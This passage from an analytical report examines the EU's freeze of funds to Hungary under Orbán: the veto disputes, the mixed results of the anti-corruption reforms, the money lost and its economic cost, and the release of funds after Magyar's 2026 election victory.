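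Other member states could get around Hungary's vetoes most easily on joint statements, which they could issue without it. When Hungary obstructed an EU-led resolution in 2022 to have the UN monitor human rights in Russia, the other 26 states presented it themselves, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026). In June 2025, 26 states issued their own summit conclusions on Ukraine after Orbán vetoed that part of the joint text for the third summit in a row, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán vetoes joint EU statement on Ukraine* (2025).

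The other 26 members had no good way around some vetoes. They can publish a statement or borrow money without Hungary, but they cannot admit a new member to the EU. Poland and Denmark each tried and failed to break the deadlock on accession while chairing the Council. According to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), the arms fund fell out of use while willing governments supported Ukraine in other ways.

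### After the change of government

The new foreign minister, Anita Orbán, said in May 2026 that Hungary would stop using its veto for political pressure, according to Harici's *Hungary's new government says it will stop using EU vetoes*. Magyar's government then lifted the block on arms refunds, which freed €6.6 billion for immediate payment, but it still refused to give Ukraine military support.

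Hungary lifted its veto on Ukraine's accession on 3 June, five days after Magyar and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on the release of €16.4 billion. Both denied that the money depended on the veto. Liboreiro, Vakulina and colleagues, in *Inside the deal that lifted Hungary's veto on Ukraine's EU accession*, quote a senior diplomat who said the release had helped the process. They also describe consultations between Hungary and Ukraine on minority rights, which began in early May and produced an agreement on schools, national symbols and the use of Hungarian in local administration.

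The timing resembles that of December 2023, and it would be inconsistent to treat only one of the two sequences as suspicious. But the 2026 sequence has a better alternative explanation. Magyar had promised before the election to repair relations with Ukraine, and he obtained concessions on the issue Hungary had given as its reason for the veto. Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Taras Kachka, said his country was offering Magyar the same terms it had offered Orbán. If so, Orbán could have settled the dispute earlier and chose not to, though Kachka had an interest in denying that Ukraine had made new concessions.

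Liboreiro, Bertuzzi and Zsiros point out in *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine's EU accession, ending two-year deadlock* that Hungary could use its veto to block the accession talks again at any time. Magyar opposes fast-track membership for Ukraine and has promised a binding referendum if the country completes the negotiations.

### Did the frozen money cause the vetoes?

Ovádek believes that veto threats forced the EU to make concessions, including paying out funds it would otherwise have withheld. Between 2011 and March 2025, Hungary reportedly blocked 18 EU decisions or statements, nine of them since October 2023. A year later, Heinz and Batista Cabanas cited Ovádek's updated count of 21 Hungarian vetoes out of 48 by all member states. These counts leave out successful threats, because a government that gets what it wants doesn't need to veto. They also don't show why Hungary blocked a decision.

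The rise after October 2023 fits the theory that Orbán was trying to get the frozen funds released, but it also fits other explanations. Müller and Slominski suggested earlier that year that Hungary was holding back on Russia sanctions so as not to alienate Poland, which strongly supported them and was protecting Hungary under Article 7. Poland's governing party lost its majority that October, so Hungary had less reason for restraint. The EU was also taking more decisions on Ukraine that Orbán disliked regardless of the funds.

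Other evidence suggests that some vetoes had causes unrelated to the freeze. Müller and Slominski cite a study that found 30 vetoes, threats and delays in EU foreign policy between 2016 and 2022, and Hungary was responsible for 60% of them. Nearly all of that period came before the EU froze any money. In February 2026 Hungary blocked sanctions on violent Israeli settlers, according to Eunews. That decision had no evident connection to EU funds. Ovádek describes Orbán's government as a "Trojan horse" for Russia and other authoritarian states. Some of Hungary's gains were changes to the measure under discussion, such as the exemption for pipeline oil from the EU's 2022 embargo on Russian crude.

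Hungary sometimes got its way without a veto. Winzen examined ten EU decisions that Hungary or Poland strongly opposed between 2017 and 2022, and judged that Hungary achieved its aims in seven. In three of those seven, including the stalled Article 7 procedure, it had neither a veto nor enough allies to block a majority, but succeeded because other governments shared its objections or preferred consensus. The sample consists of disputes that made headlines on one news site, so it is weak evidence about routine business, where Hungary usually voted with the majority. Coman (2024), in *Backsliding Populist Governments in the Council*, reports that Hungary opposed or abstained on only 82 of the 1,551 laws the Council adopted from 2009 to 2023.

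Müller and Slominski concluded in 2023 that hostage-taking had brought Hungary "only limited success", especially in recovering its funds. The later record mostly supports them, unless the Commission did trade the €10.2 billion that December. Blauberger and Sedelmeier argue in *Sanctioning democratic backsliding in the European Union* (2024) that governments long reluctant to defend the EU's values became more willing to impose sanctions once Hungary and Poland began disrupting common policies. On that account, Orbán's vetoes also hurt Hungary by helping to build the majority that froze its money.

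## Did the freeze change what Orbán's government did?

Orbán's government passed most of the anti-corruption laws it had promised the EU, but those laws did little to curb corruption up to the election of April 2026. The government set up a watchdog, a task force and a new court procedure, but gave none of them the power to compel anyone to act. The clearest practical improvement was in competition for public contracts, though the figures are disputed. While the money was frozen, Hungary moved further from the EU's standards on the rights of gay and transgender people and on the funding of civil society.

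Much of the detail comes from Amnesty International Hungary's *Assessment of Hungary’s compliance with conditions to access European Union funds* (2025). Amnesty wrote it with the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights group, and two anti-corruption organisations, K-Monitor and Transparency International Hungary. Some of these groups had sat on the task force they were judging and had often clashed with the government there, so they are not neutral, but the Commission reached similar conclusions on most points.

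The groups also tracked the 27 super milestones, which Hungary should have completed by the end of 2022. Amnesty International Hungary and its partners published a first count in November 2023, and Amnesty International Hungary (2024) provides a second.

| Date of count | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 13 | 12 | 2 |
| November 2024 | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| November 2025 | 17 | 9 | 1 |

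### The Integrity Authority

The authority opened in November 2022. Two years later it had about 100 staff, an adequate budget and, in the view of Amnesty International Hungary and its partners, the independence it needed. It published its first reports on time, closed 15 investigations and filed five criminal complaints.

The problem was the authority's limited powers. It could lose control over projects withdrawn from EU funding, and in November 2022 Hungary agreed to close this gap through a later milestone in its recovery plan. The European Commission (2022) refused to count that promise as a completed reform. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13.12.2023* (2023) still listed the gap among eleven unresolved problems in the anti-corruption package, and Hungary had notified no new measure to solve any of them. The authority also had no access to databases it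 needed to check officials' assets, and the bodies that manage EU funds often ignored its recommendations.

The government answered the authority's annual reports in writing, as it was required to. It responded favourably to about 20% of the recommendations in 2023 and 23% in 2024, excluding those on asset declarations, on which it took no public position. It committed to concrete action on two of the roughly 50 recommendations in the next report. Such a commitment is a stricter test than a favourable response, which did not always come with a plan, but by either measure the authority had little influence on policy.

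In January 2025 police carried out a raid in a criminal investigation of the authority's president, Ferenc Biró. Prosecutors suspected him of abusing his office, partly by leasing a car for his wife's private use. He denied this. By November prosecutors had neither charged him nor closed the case, although the allegations were fairly simple. Amnesty International Hungary and its partners saw this as intimidation, since prosecutors had pursued far larger corruption cases much less vigorously. No public evidence proves a political motive, and the head of a watchdog should not be exempt from investigation. But while the case stayed open, Biró had a personal reason to avoid antagonising prosecutors, whose handling of corruption was one of the EU's main concerns.

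### The Anti-Corruption Task Force

As Hungary had promised, the task force first met in December 2022 with ten members from state bodies, ten from outside government and the Integrity Authority's president. It produced its first report on time in March 2023, but the government accepted only the proposals that its own delegates had supported.

The next report left out party financing, lobbying and individual corruption cases. K-Monitor, Transparency International Hungary and the investigative news site Átlátszó voted against it. Seven of the ten outside members then backed an alternative report, but the law recognises such a report only if all the outside members agree. The government did not respond to it.

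In 2025 the task force failed to adopt a report on 2024. The outside members wanted to cover the purchase of ventilators and the case of Elios, a company linked to Orbán's son-in-law. The state delegates rejected these as "political statements". Neither side's draft won a majority, and Biró abstained, saying that his authority had only an administrative role. The task force then limited its next report to anti-corruption education.

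All members of the body the EU had called for, including the state delegates, had supported changes to the law that would have helped it work better. The government declined to propose them, arguing that under the EU's condition it could not alter the legal framework without the Commission's consent.

### Asset declarations

Hungary had promised that more officials would declare more of their wealth, in a free public database, with penalties for false declarations. It extended the duty to more people, but the declarations became less informative than before the EU began its procedure. Officials no longer had to list all their property, and could give their income as a range instead of an exact figure. They could also hide wealth in private equity funds, where nobody could check it.

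The public got a searchable PDF of about 2,000 pages covering only members of parliament, instead of a database for all officials. The government missed its own deadlines of April and May 2024 for electronic filing and a system of penalties, and in late 2025 it was still reporting "consultations" on both. K-Monitor found more than ten errors in MPs' declarations that year, and the MPs corrected them without any penalty.

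Hungary did introduce one severe penalty in 2025, for Hungarian members of the European Parliament. They now had to file declarations in Hungary as well, and could lose their seats if they broke the rules. Magyar, by then the leading opposition politician, was an MEP. Amnesty International Hungary and its partners thought the law's only purpose was probably to create a means of investigating him. Ministers still faced no effective penalty, so it is hard to see another reason for starting with MEPs.

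### Tenders with a single bidder

Public procurement was the area where Hungary accepted numerical targets, with separate limits for EU-funded and nationally funded tenders. The single-bid shares below come from Amnesty International Hungary and its partners.

| Year | EU-funded tenders | Limit | Nationally funded tenders | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13.3% | 15% | 31.3% | 32% |
| 2023 | 5.5% | 15% | 29% | 24% |
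| 2024 | 4.2% (government) or 12.7% (Integrity Authority) | 15% | 22% | 15% |

Hungary met every target for EU-funded tenders and missed the last two for national ones. The groups concluded that the reforms had failed outside EU-funded projects. That conclusion seems too harsh, because the national share still fell by about nine percentage points in two years. According to the European Parliament, the Commission also found in July 2025 that competition had improved.

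The government's figures may overstate the improvement in EU-funded tenders. If the Integrity Authority's 12.7% is right and comparable with the earlier figures, the share barely changed between 2022 and 2024. The authority also warned of "supporting bids", in which a second firm bids without expecting to win, to make the tender appear competitive.

The targets also excluded framework agreements. Under these, a central purchasing body chooses a supplier, often for several years, and most public institutions must then buy from that supplier. An expert group working on the government's performance review found that 69% of these agreements had only one bidder. The group wanted to examine how far a few firms dominated public contracts, but the state agency in charge refused.

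The government considered its reforms a success. In March 2025 it counted 22 of the 28 measures in its plan to increase competition as complete and reported a "clear positive trend". It also maintained that it had met the milestones for a public procurement database. The database did open in September 2022 with the required search and download functions, but in 2025 its operators limited each search to 180 days and split the downloads into annual files. Anyone looking for patterns of favouritism over several years then had to combine data from multiple searches or files.

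### Court review of dropped corruption cases

From January 2023, anyone could ask a judge to review a decision by police or prosecutors to drop a corruption case. If the judge ordered them to continue and they dropped it again, the applicant could ask for permission to prosecute privately.

The court received 38 requests in 2023 and granted five. In 2024 it received 80 and granted six. Nobody brought a private prosecution in either year. Most published decisions concerned minor complaints about officials, and judges rejected many of the early requests because the applicant had no lawyer or had missed the one-month deadline. Applicants also saw only an anonymised extract from the case file, which made it hard to build their own case.

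The procedure had some effect. K-Monitor found that judges could provide a real remedy when a case reached them. In April 2025 Péter Polt, then prosecutor general, said the judges' approach violated the rule of law and compared it to a "triggered detonator". But Hungary never solved the main problem the Council had identified in 2022. The Commission found in July 2025 that the judges' rulings still did not bind prosecutors. The government had promised to review the procedure by December 2023, but almost two years later the draft review was still waiting for a minister's decision.

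Results in the criminal courts did not improve either. The Commission reported that corruption convictions had fallen and that Hungary had made no progress in building a record of high-level cases. In a 2025 survey, 88% of Hungarians said corruption was widespread, against an EU average of 69%, according to bne IntelliNews' *EC slams Hungary over rule-of-law backsliding in latest report*. Such surveys measure opinion, so they cannot show whether corruption rose or fell.

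### The boards of the public interest trusts

Some politicians resigned from trust boards after the EU objected to conflicts of interest, but the government waited until November 2024 to change the rules. The new law would have limited board members to two six-year terms and excluded most senior officials. It still allowed the prime minister's political advisers and government commissioners to serve, and it applied only to trusts that ran universities and received EU funds.

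Under an unusual clause, the law would take effect only if the EU first lifted its ban on grants to the trusts. The Commission rejected this arrangement, as Daily News Hungary's *Erasmus+ funds in jeopardy* reports, and decided on 16 December 2024 to keep the ban. Commission officials also objected that the law did not cover all the trusts, and denied the government's claim that there had been no negotiations on the conflict-of-interest rules, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian model-changed universities remain outside of the Erasmus and Horizon programmes* (2024).

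The Commission could not check how a law worked before it was in force, and it had good reason to doubt this government in particular, because the government had quickly weakened its 2022 rules for the trusts. The government's caution is still understandable if it expected the Commission to accept the reform and then ask for more. Hungary challenged the decision at the EU's General Court. The law never took effect, and in late 2025 the construction and transport minister, János Lázár, still sat on the board of a climate foundation. That year the government also set up another trust, for the ZalaZONE vehicle test track, with a government commissioner as chair.

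### New restrictions while the money was frozen

To satisfy the EU, the Hungarian government brought members of Transparency International Hungary and Átlátszó onto the official Anti-Corruption Task Force. It then let the Sovereignty Protection Office, another official body created in December 2023, investigate both watchdogs over foreign influence. The office also described EU grants as a risk to Hungarian sovereignty.

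In May 2025 a member of the governing majority proposed a much tougher law. It would have let the government blacklist organisations, news outlets and companies that used foreign money to "influence public life". The authorities could then have closed them down, blocked their foreign funding and monitored their bank accounts, and those listed would have had no effective way to appeal. More than 100 MPs, including Orbán, signed the bill. The majority postponed the vote in June, and the bill was still pending in November. It is unclear whether the risk to EU funds contributed to the delay.

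The restrictions on Pride marches went directly against one of the EU's conditions. Instead of changing the child protection law, parliament extended its limits on material about homosexuality and gender transition to public gatherings in March 2025, in a two-day procedure, as eucrim reports. People who attended a banned march could be fined up to €500, and police could use facial recognition to identify them. A constitutional amendment in April then placed children's right to protection above every other right except the right to life. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest in June. After a smaller march in Pécs in October, police questioned the organiser as a suspect in a crime that carries up to a year in prison.

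The judicial reform of 2023, which had unlocked €10.2 billion, had more lasting effects. The Commission found in July 2025 that the National Judicial Council was still using its new powers and that the Kúria was assigning cases properly. But the government had since changed the rules on judges' careers without always consulting the council, and several of its members had resigned in protest. The Kúria had also issued binding decisions that made it harder for lower courts to apply EU law directly. By mid-January 2026, according to Amnesty International Hungary (2026) and other groups, the government had taken no systematic steps to carry out the Commission's recommendations on the courts.

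### Why the freeze achieved so little more

The threat of losing money seems to have achieved more than the freeze itself, at least on corruption. Hungary offered the Integrity Authority, the task force and the court review within five months of the European Commission's notification in April 2022, and it passed the main laws before the Council voted that December. The timing makes it very unlikely that the government would have done this without the pressure. During the first year of the freeze, it did not notify the Commission of any further anti-corruption reforms, and the Commission concluded that the EU budget remained "at the same level of risk". A year later Hungary had still not notified it of anything that would release the suspended cohesion money, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles*.

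The all-or-nothing rule for the recovery money is one possible reason, but it cannot explain the government's choices after December 2023. The Commission had accepted the court reforms by then, so the main obstacle to both lifting the €6.3 billion suspension and receiving about €10 billion in recovery money was the anti-corruption measures, which the government left unfinished.

A better explanation is that these reforms threatened the government itself. It could accept a watchdog that published reports and a task force it could outvote or ignore. Requiring prosecutors to obey a judge's order, or officials to reveal all their assets, could have exposed ministers and the businesspeople around them. Orbán apparently gave that risk more weight than some €16 billion for the country.

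Hungary also kept its asylum policies under financial pressure. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier ruling on the treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary continued to push people back across the Serbian border. A year later it extended a separate rule until at least the end of 2026. That rule, which the Court had already found unlawful, forces most asylum seekers to begin their application at an embassy abroad.

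The government put more effort into reaching the money by other routes. It applied to move €156 million of blocked cohesion funds under a rule that allows small changes without the Commission's approval. In September 2025 the Commission agreed to transfer €545 million, including €395 million of blocked funds, to new priorities for strategic technologies. The Commission still refused to reimburse the spending, but the transfer entitled Hungary to extra advances. The European Parliament noted reports that the transfer was linked to Hungary's consent to sanctions on Russia.

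The government also drafted a new recovery plan as the facility's 2026 deadline approached. The draft cancelled several investments in water, transport and energy and assigned a large share of the money to the state-owned development bank, MFB. These changes would have made it easier to use the money in time, but the super milestones still applied.

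## Who paid for the freeze, and did it help to change the government?

Hungary permanently lost about €2.1 billion of the €6.3 billion that the Council suspended in 2022. Its taxpayers also covered costs that the EU would otherwise have reimbursed, and students and researchers at the trust universities missed exchanges and grants that later payments cannot replace. In the April 2026 election, Péter Magyar promised to recover the EU money. The freeze probably helped him win, but the evidence does not show how much.

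### How €6.3 billion became €4.2 billion

Under the conditionality regulation, the EU can restore each annual instalment of the suspended money only until the end of the second year after the year it belongs to. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2023) corrected a cross-reference in this rule but did not change the time limit.

Hungary therefore had until the end of 2024 to recover the 2022 instalment and until the end of 2025 for the 2023 instalment. It missed both deadlines. The figures for the losses come from the Commission's reply to a Hungarian news site, published in Telex's *Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion* (2026).

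| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Suspended in December 2022 | €6.3 billion |
| Instalment for 2022, lost at the end of 2024 | €1.04 billion |
| Instalment for 2023, lost at the end of 2025 | €1.08 billion |
| Left to release | €4.18 billion |

The remainder rounds to the €4.2 billion that the Council released on 13 October 2026, so the two lapsed instalments account for the entire difference. Without the release, the instalment for 2024 would have lapsed eleven weeks later. According to Fortune (2025), Hungary's first such loss was also the first that the EU had ever enforced.

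The programmes continue after funds lapse, but with less EU money. In July 2025 the Commission told Hungary to rewrite its financing plans within two months to reflect the first loss. The government could add national money or reduce what it had promised to fund. If it did neither, the Commission would cut every part of the programmes by the same proportion.

Some published totals are much higher. Euromaidan Press' *The €35 billion Hungary lost while Orbán picked fights with Brussels* (2026) appeared two days after the election, when Hungary could still recover most of the frozen money. The German news agency dpa reported that about €17 billion, roughly 8% of Hungary's annual output, was frozen at the start of 2026. The €2.12 billion that had lapsed by then was about 1% of annual output.

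Inflation also reduces the value of money that arrives late. Consumer prices in Hungary rose by about 21% between 2022 and 2024, while the forint lost only about 1% against the euro, according to data in the International Monetary Fund's regular review of the economy, *Hungary 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). A fixed sum in euros therefore bought roughly a sixth less in Hungary in 2024 than in 2022, although construction costs may have changed at a different rate.

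### The asylum fine

Hungary also refused to pay the €200 million asylum fine of June 2024 and the daily penalties that came with it, so the Commission deducted them from EU money due to the country. The Commission said in a reply published on AsktheEU, a website for requests for EU documents, that it had demanded seven months of daily penalties, or €217 million. By then it had recovered the €200 million fine and three months of penalties, €293 million in all, plus interest.

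In early 2026, Freund, the German MEP, put the accumulated daily penalties at €575 million. He added the €200 million and the two lapsed instalments to get €2.875 billion in permanent losses. At the same daily rate, the penalties would have reached about €670 million by the election. His total is a reasonable estimate of what Orbán's disputes with the EU had cost in lost grants and fines, but Hungary would have owed the asylum fine even if the EU had never frozen any funds.

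### How much of Hungary's weak growth came from the freeze?

The Hungarian economy had relied heavily on EU money. GKI, an economic research institute in Budapest, puts the net inflow since 2004 at an average of 2.8% of GDP a year. Using a model, it estimates that the economy would have grown by 0.7% a year between 2004 and 2023 without this money, instead of 2.1%. Over 20 years, that difference would make the economy about 30% larger.

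GKI's estimate is probably too high. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csodatevő varázsszer az EU-pénz* (2026) reports an IMF analysis of the countries that joined the EU in 2004. The analysis found that membership may have raised their GDP per head by more than 30% within ten years, and that most of the gain came from higher productivity rather than directly from EU money. GKI attributes a similar gain, though over a period twice as long, to the money alone. It also acknowledges that Hungary often overpaid for projects that achieved little.

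The IMF's figures show how the economy weakened. Those for 2025 are forecasts.

| Year | GDP growth | Investment as a share of GDP | Average yield on five-year government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.2% | 27.3% | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 4.3% | 27.8% | 8.1% |
| 2023 | −0.8% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| 2024 | 0.5% | 23.4% | 6.2% |
| 2025 | 0.7% | 21.6% | 6.6% |

A sudden loss of EU cash cannot explain why Hungary's economy shrank in 2023. According to GKI, the country received €4.5 billion to €5 billion a year from 2018 to 2023, because the EU was still paying for projects under earlier budgets. Inflation, which averaged 17.1% in 2023, is a more likely cause. The freeze may already have discouraged some investors, but that effect is hard to measure.

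The effect of the missing money is easier to see in 2025. In June the government raised that year's cash deficit target from 4.7% to 5.3% of GDP because it expected less from the recovery facility. *Hungary Becomes Net Contributor to the European Union*, an article in Hungarian Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to Orbán, reported that Hungary was now paying more into the EU budget than it received, although figures for the last two months of the year were not yet available.

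Investment fell by about 20% in two years, according to the OECD. The freeze cannot account for all of this. IMF figures show investment falling by about six percentage points of GDP between 2022 and 2025, but even in a good year between 2018 and 2023, EU transfers came to only 3.7% of GDP, and part of that went to farmers and training schemes.

The government also cut public investment to reduce its deficit. bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian economy faces weak growth, slow path to price stability* reports a forecast that government investment would fall to about 3.9% of GDP in 2025, closer to the EU average. The IMF noted that the cohesion money released around the end of 2023 was reaching Hungary slowly, so part of the shortfall was in money the EU had already unblocked.

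Economists at the IMF listed the suspension of EU funds as one reason Hungary's productivity had fallen behind its neighbours'. The others were the state's heavy presence in key sectors, distortive taxes and frequent changes of regulation. For 2024, the European Commission (2025) blamed weak demand abroad, worsening business confidence and lower investment. The Council of the EU (2026) added that Hungary's inflation and labour costs had risen faster than almost anywhere else in the EU, even though the economy was stagnating.

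Germany's slowdown hurt all of Central Europe, so it cannot explain why Hungary did worse than its neighbours. *Eco Perspectives* (2026), from the French bank BNP Paribas, reports that Hungary's growth in 2025 was the weakest in the region, at 0.3%, and contrasts it with Poland and the Czech Republic. The gap must come largely from conditions within Hungary, which include the freeze but also price caps, special taxes on profitable industries and high inflation.

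Hungary's economic problems also outlasted the freeze. In October 2026, IMF staff still found weak investment, wages that had outgrown productivity and pressure from an ageing population, according to Portfolio.hu's *Megszólalt az IMF Magyarországról* (2026). The staff expected a deficit of 7% to 7.5% of GDP for the year. The freeze appears to have deepened and prolonged a slump that had mostly other causes.

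### Borrowing costs and the Chinese loan

A government that loses grants can borrow instead, but it then has to repay the money with interest. Hungary was already borrowing at high rates when the Council first suspended funds in the last weeks of 2022. The average yield on its five-year bonds rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2022, mostly because of high inflation. Uncertainty over EU funds may have kept yields higher afterwards, but the IMF did not estimate by how much.

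Hungary also borrowed more in foreign currencies, issuing bonds in euros, dollars and Chinese yuan. By mid-2025, 31.3% of its debt was in foreign currencies, above the government's own limit of 30%.

In April 2024 Hungary borrowed €1 billion from the state-backed China Development Bank, Export-Import Bank of China and Bank of China. The US International Trade Administration's *Hungary Infrastructure U.S. subcontracting opportunities for Chinese-funded projects* describes it as the largest single loan in Hungary's debt, excluding bonds. The government did not announce the deal. Its debt agency confirmed the loan in July, after the financial site Portfolio found it in public data, and expected such financing to become more common, according to Caixin Global (2024).

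The agency said the loan would pay for infrastructure and energy projects, among other things. According to an AFP report carried by Solar Daily, Hungary took out the loan eight days after postponing many public investments, while growth was weak and the EU was withholding money. This suggests the loan partly replaced EU funds. But Hungary had borrowed from China before, for the railway between Budapest and Belgrade, and Orbán wanted closer economic ties with Beijing anyway.

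The debt agency disclosed the terms of the Chinese loan only after the 2026 election, as Daily News Hungary's *Details emerged of Hungary's giga loan from China* reports. Hungary paid about €8 million in fees, and the interest rate is 1.5 percentage points above a standard European bank rate. At the time of the disclosure, the interest rate was about 3.9%, or some €39 million a year. The loan was almost the same size as the instalment of EU grants that lapsed at the end of 2024, but Magyar's government must repay the loan in full in April 2027.

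An analyst at the bank ING told the Budapest Business Journal that confidence in the new government had strengthened the forint and kept bond yields favourable. Investors probably expected the EU to release the funds, but they may also have expected more predictable policies, so the market reaction doesn't measure the cost of the freeze alone.

### Did the duty to pay recipients protect them?

The government's duty to keep paying recipients with signed grants during the freeze seems to have worked largely as intended. Telex explained that successful applicants would still receive their money. When the EU refused to reimburse the government, Hungarian taxpayers therefore covered the cost of projects such as a town's new tram line or school insulation.

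But the duty did not help towns that had not yet won a grant. Telex warned that the authorities might never open some calls for applications once their funding had lapsed. Local councils and building firms stood to lose most, because the suspended programmes paid largely for public works. Their losses are hard to count because the projects never began. The government's postponement of public investments in 2024 had a similar effect, because contractors had no claim to the postponed work.

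Márton Nagy, the economy minister, denied that the economy was short of money. He pointed out that the authorities had opened tenders worth much more than the available EU funds. This may have kept work going for a while, but the state then had to cover the difference while it was already cutting investment.

The duty helped students and researchers at the trust universities even less. Because new grants were banned, the government owed nobody a payment. Exchanges under older grants could continue, but fewer of those grants remained each year. Someone who began a three-year degree in autumn 2023 could graduate before the university regained access to Erasmus+. Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, which had remained a state university, kept its access throughout, so students' chances depended on an ownership decision they had not made.

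By the summer of 2023, trust universities were already complaining of losses worth millions of euros, according to Telex. The government set up replacement programmes with billions of forints, including the Pannónia scholarships for study abroad. These helped some students to travel, but Hungarian taxpayers were now paying for something the EU budget had funded. National money is also a poor substitute for Horizon Europe, because much of the programme's value comes from joining research teams across several countries.

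In May 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Hungarian students would be able to use Erasmus+ again from the next academic year, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026). But the Council did not lift the ban until October. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that the Hungarian government then expected the exchange and research programmes to resume in spring 2027 (more than four years after the ban began), once the universities had the necessary agreements.

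### How the parties campaigned on the money

Orbán's government insisted it had met the EU's conditions. On 31 December 2024, the day the first instalment lapsed, the EU affairs minister, János Bóka, wrote on Facebook that Brussels wanted to take the money away for political reasons (Brussels Signal, *Hungary loses €1 billion in EU funds for ‘political reasons’*, 2024). Tamás Menczer, Fidesz's communications director, said that people lose a phone or a handkerchief, but not EU funds. A year later, Tibor Navracsics, the minister who had negotiated with the Commission, admitted that Hungary would lose money.

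The government had largely stopped trying to meet the conditions. Bóka said in 2024 that it now saw them as a political problem rather than a legal one. The government asked the Commission for a reassessment only once, at the end of 2024, and only for the trusts. It planned instead to recover the money in negotiations over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, where it would have a veto. In July 2025 Orbán expected those talks to last at least two years. By then Hungary would have lost a further instalment, as well as its €10.4 billion from the recovery facility, whose conditions it had to meet by September 2026.

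Magyar promised to bring home 8 trillion forints, then worth about €21 billion, which was more than the €17 billion the Commission counted as frozen. Fidesz also told voters that the money would come after the election if it won. Navracsics argued that the Commission was waiting for a new government and would have to negotiate once Orbán was re-elected. Nagy made a similar promise and also said that the EU wanted to abolish pensioners' extra month of payments, a claim Telex called a lie.

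Magyar's promise was easier to believe because voters had seen what happened in Poland. Donald Tusk had campaigned there in 2023 on unblocking EU funds, and the Commission released a large share of them soon after he took power. Hungarian Conservative called this the "Polish playbook" and accused the Commission of blackmailing Hungary to help the opposition. But Orbán's government had proposed the anti-corruption reforms and could have completed them at any time before the vote. Still, when the Commission withholds money from one government and pays its successor within weeks of taking office, it will struggle to convince the losing side that politics played no part.

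The dispute returned two months before the vote, when the Court's advocate general concluded that the Commission had released €10.2 billion unlawfully in 2023. Orbán called repaying it "completely absurd". His political director, Balázs Orbán, said that Hungary had become a target because it no longer followed the European elite's script, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán calls repayment ‘absurd’ as EU court opinion questions EUR 10 billion*.

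### Did the freeze help to defeat Orbán?

On 12 April 2026 Tisza won more than two thirds of the seats on a record turnout, according to the country analysis *Hungary* (2026). By then the freeze had lasted more than three years, but Fidesz's decline did not follow it closely. In the European election of June 2024, 18 months after the Council's decision, Fidesz still came first with about 45% of the vote, compared with about 30% for Tisza.

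Magyar's rise began with a scandal unrelated to EU funds. In February 2024 President Katalin Novák resigned after pardoning a man who had helped to cover up child abuse. Magyar, until then a Fidesz insider, publicly broke with the party and soon became the leading opposition politician. Hungarians had also just endured the worst inflation in the EU, and Fidesz had governed for 14 years. These would have been serious problems for Orbán even if the EU had paid Hungary in full.

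The freeze could have hurt Fidesz politically in several ways. It weakened the economy somewhat, and governments usually lose votes when the economy is weaker. It gave Magyar a concrete promise that linked two complaints, corruption and low living standards. It may also have left fewer EU-funded contracts for firms close to Fidesz. If those firms helped the party stay in power, the freeze would have weakened it in a way that opinion polls could not detect. This is plausible, but researchers would have to trace both the firms' contracts and their support for Fidesz to establish it.

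Outside pressure can also help a government, because voters may blame the institution that withholds the money. Orbán had spent years telling Hungarians that Brussels was punishing them for defending their country. He lost, so any backlash was too weak to save him, but it may have kept some voters who would otherwise have left. Researchers can test for this with a survey experiment, by telling some randomly chosen respondents about the sanctions and comparing their support for the government with the other respondents'. But such an experiment measures the response to a single message, whereas Hungarian voters heard both parties' versions for years.

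Polls about voters' reasons have a similar limitation. Someone who names the cost of living may be thinking partly of the missing EU funds, and a voter who cites the funds may have turned against Fidesz long before for another reason. The freeze also applied to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group. Poland is the closest parallel, because its government also lost an election while EU funds were frozen, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of the freeze from that of everything else those governments had done.

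The defeat was so large that, if the freeze swayed only a few per cent of voters, Magyar would probably have become prime minister without it. The freeze could still have decided whether he got the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, because Hungary's electoral system turns small differences in votes into larger differences in seats.

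## What did Hungary have to do in 2026 to recover the money?

Tisza's two-thirds majority let Magyar's government pass any law the EU had asked for. But Hungary had to complete the reforms and investments in its recovery plan by 31 August 2026, less than four months after Magyar took office, or lose about €10 billion for good. By early December the Council had released €4.2 billion of cohesion money and the Commission had provisionally cleared almost all of the recovery money, though no payment of the recovery money had been reported. Funds tied to the child protection law and the treatment of asylum seekers stayed blocked.

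### From the May agreement to the November clearance

On 29 May, Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen reached a political agreement on €16.4 billion. According to Euronews' *Hungary meets deadline to unlock full €10bn EU Recovery Funds* (2026), this consisted of €10 billion from the recovery facility and €6.4 billion of cohesion funds. The agreement did not release any money, because each fund has its own legal procedure.

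| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Magyar and von der Leyen agree on the release | None (political agreement) | €16.4 billion |
| 10 July | Council approves a new recovery plan | Recovery facility regulation | €10 billion |
| 9 September | Hungary notifies the Commission that it has met the conditions for lifting the 2022 measures | Conditionality regulation | €4.2 billion |
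| 23 September | Commission proposes lifting the measures | Conditionality regulation | €4.2 billion |
| 30 September | Hungary requests its first and final recovery payment | Recovery facility regulation | €10 billion |
| 13 October | Council lifts the measures | Conditionality regulation | €4.2 billion |
| 20 November | Commission provisionally clears the payment request, with one exception | Recovery facility regulation | Up to €10 billion |

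The same money appears at several steps, and the €4.2 billion is part of the €6.4 billion of cohesion funds.

The procedure under the conditionality regulation took 34 days. Euronews' *Hungary takes one more step to normalise relations with Brussels* (2026) describes the formal notification that began it. Euronews' *Von der Leyen says Hungary 'strengthened rule of law', unlocks €4.2bn* (2026) covers the announcement two weeks later. The second headline is slightly premature, since the Commission could only propose the release and the money stayed suspended until the ministers voted. The Commission and the ministers each acted within the month that the regulation normally allows them.

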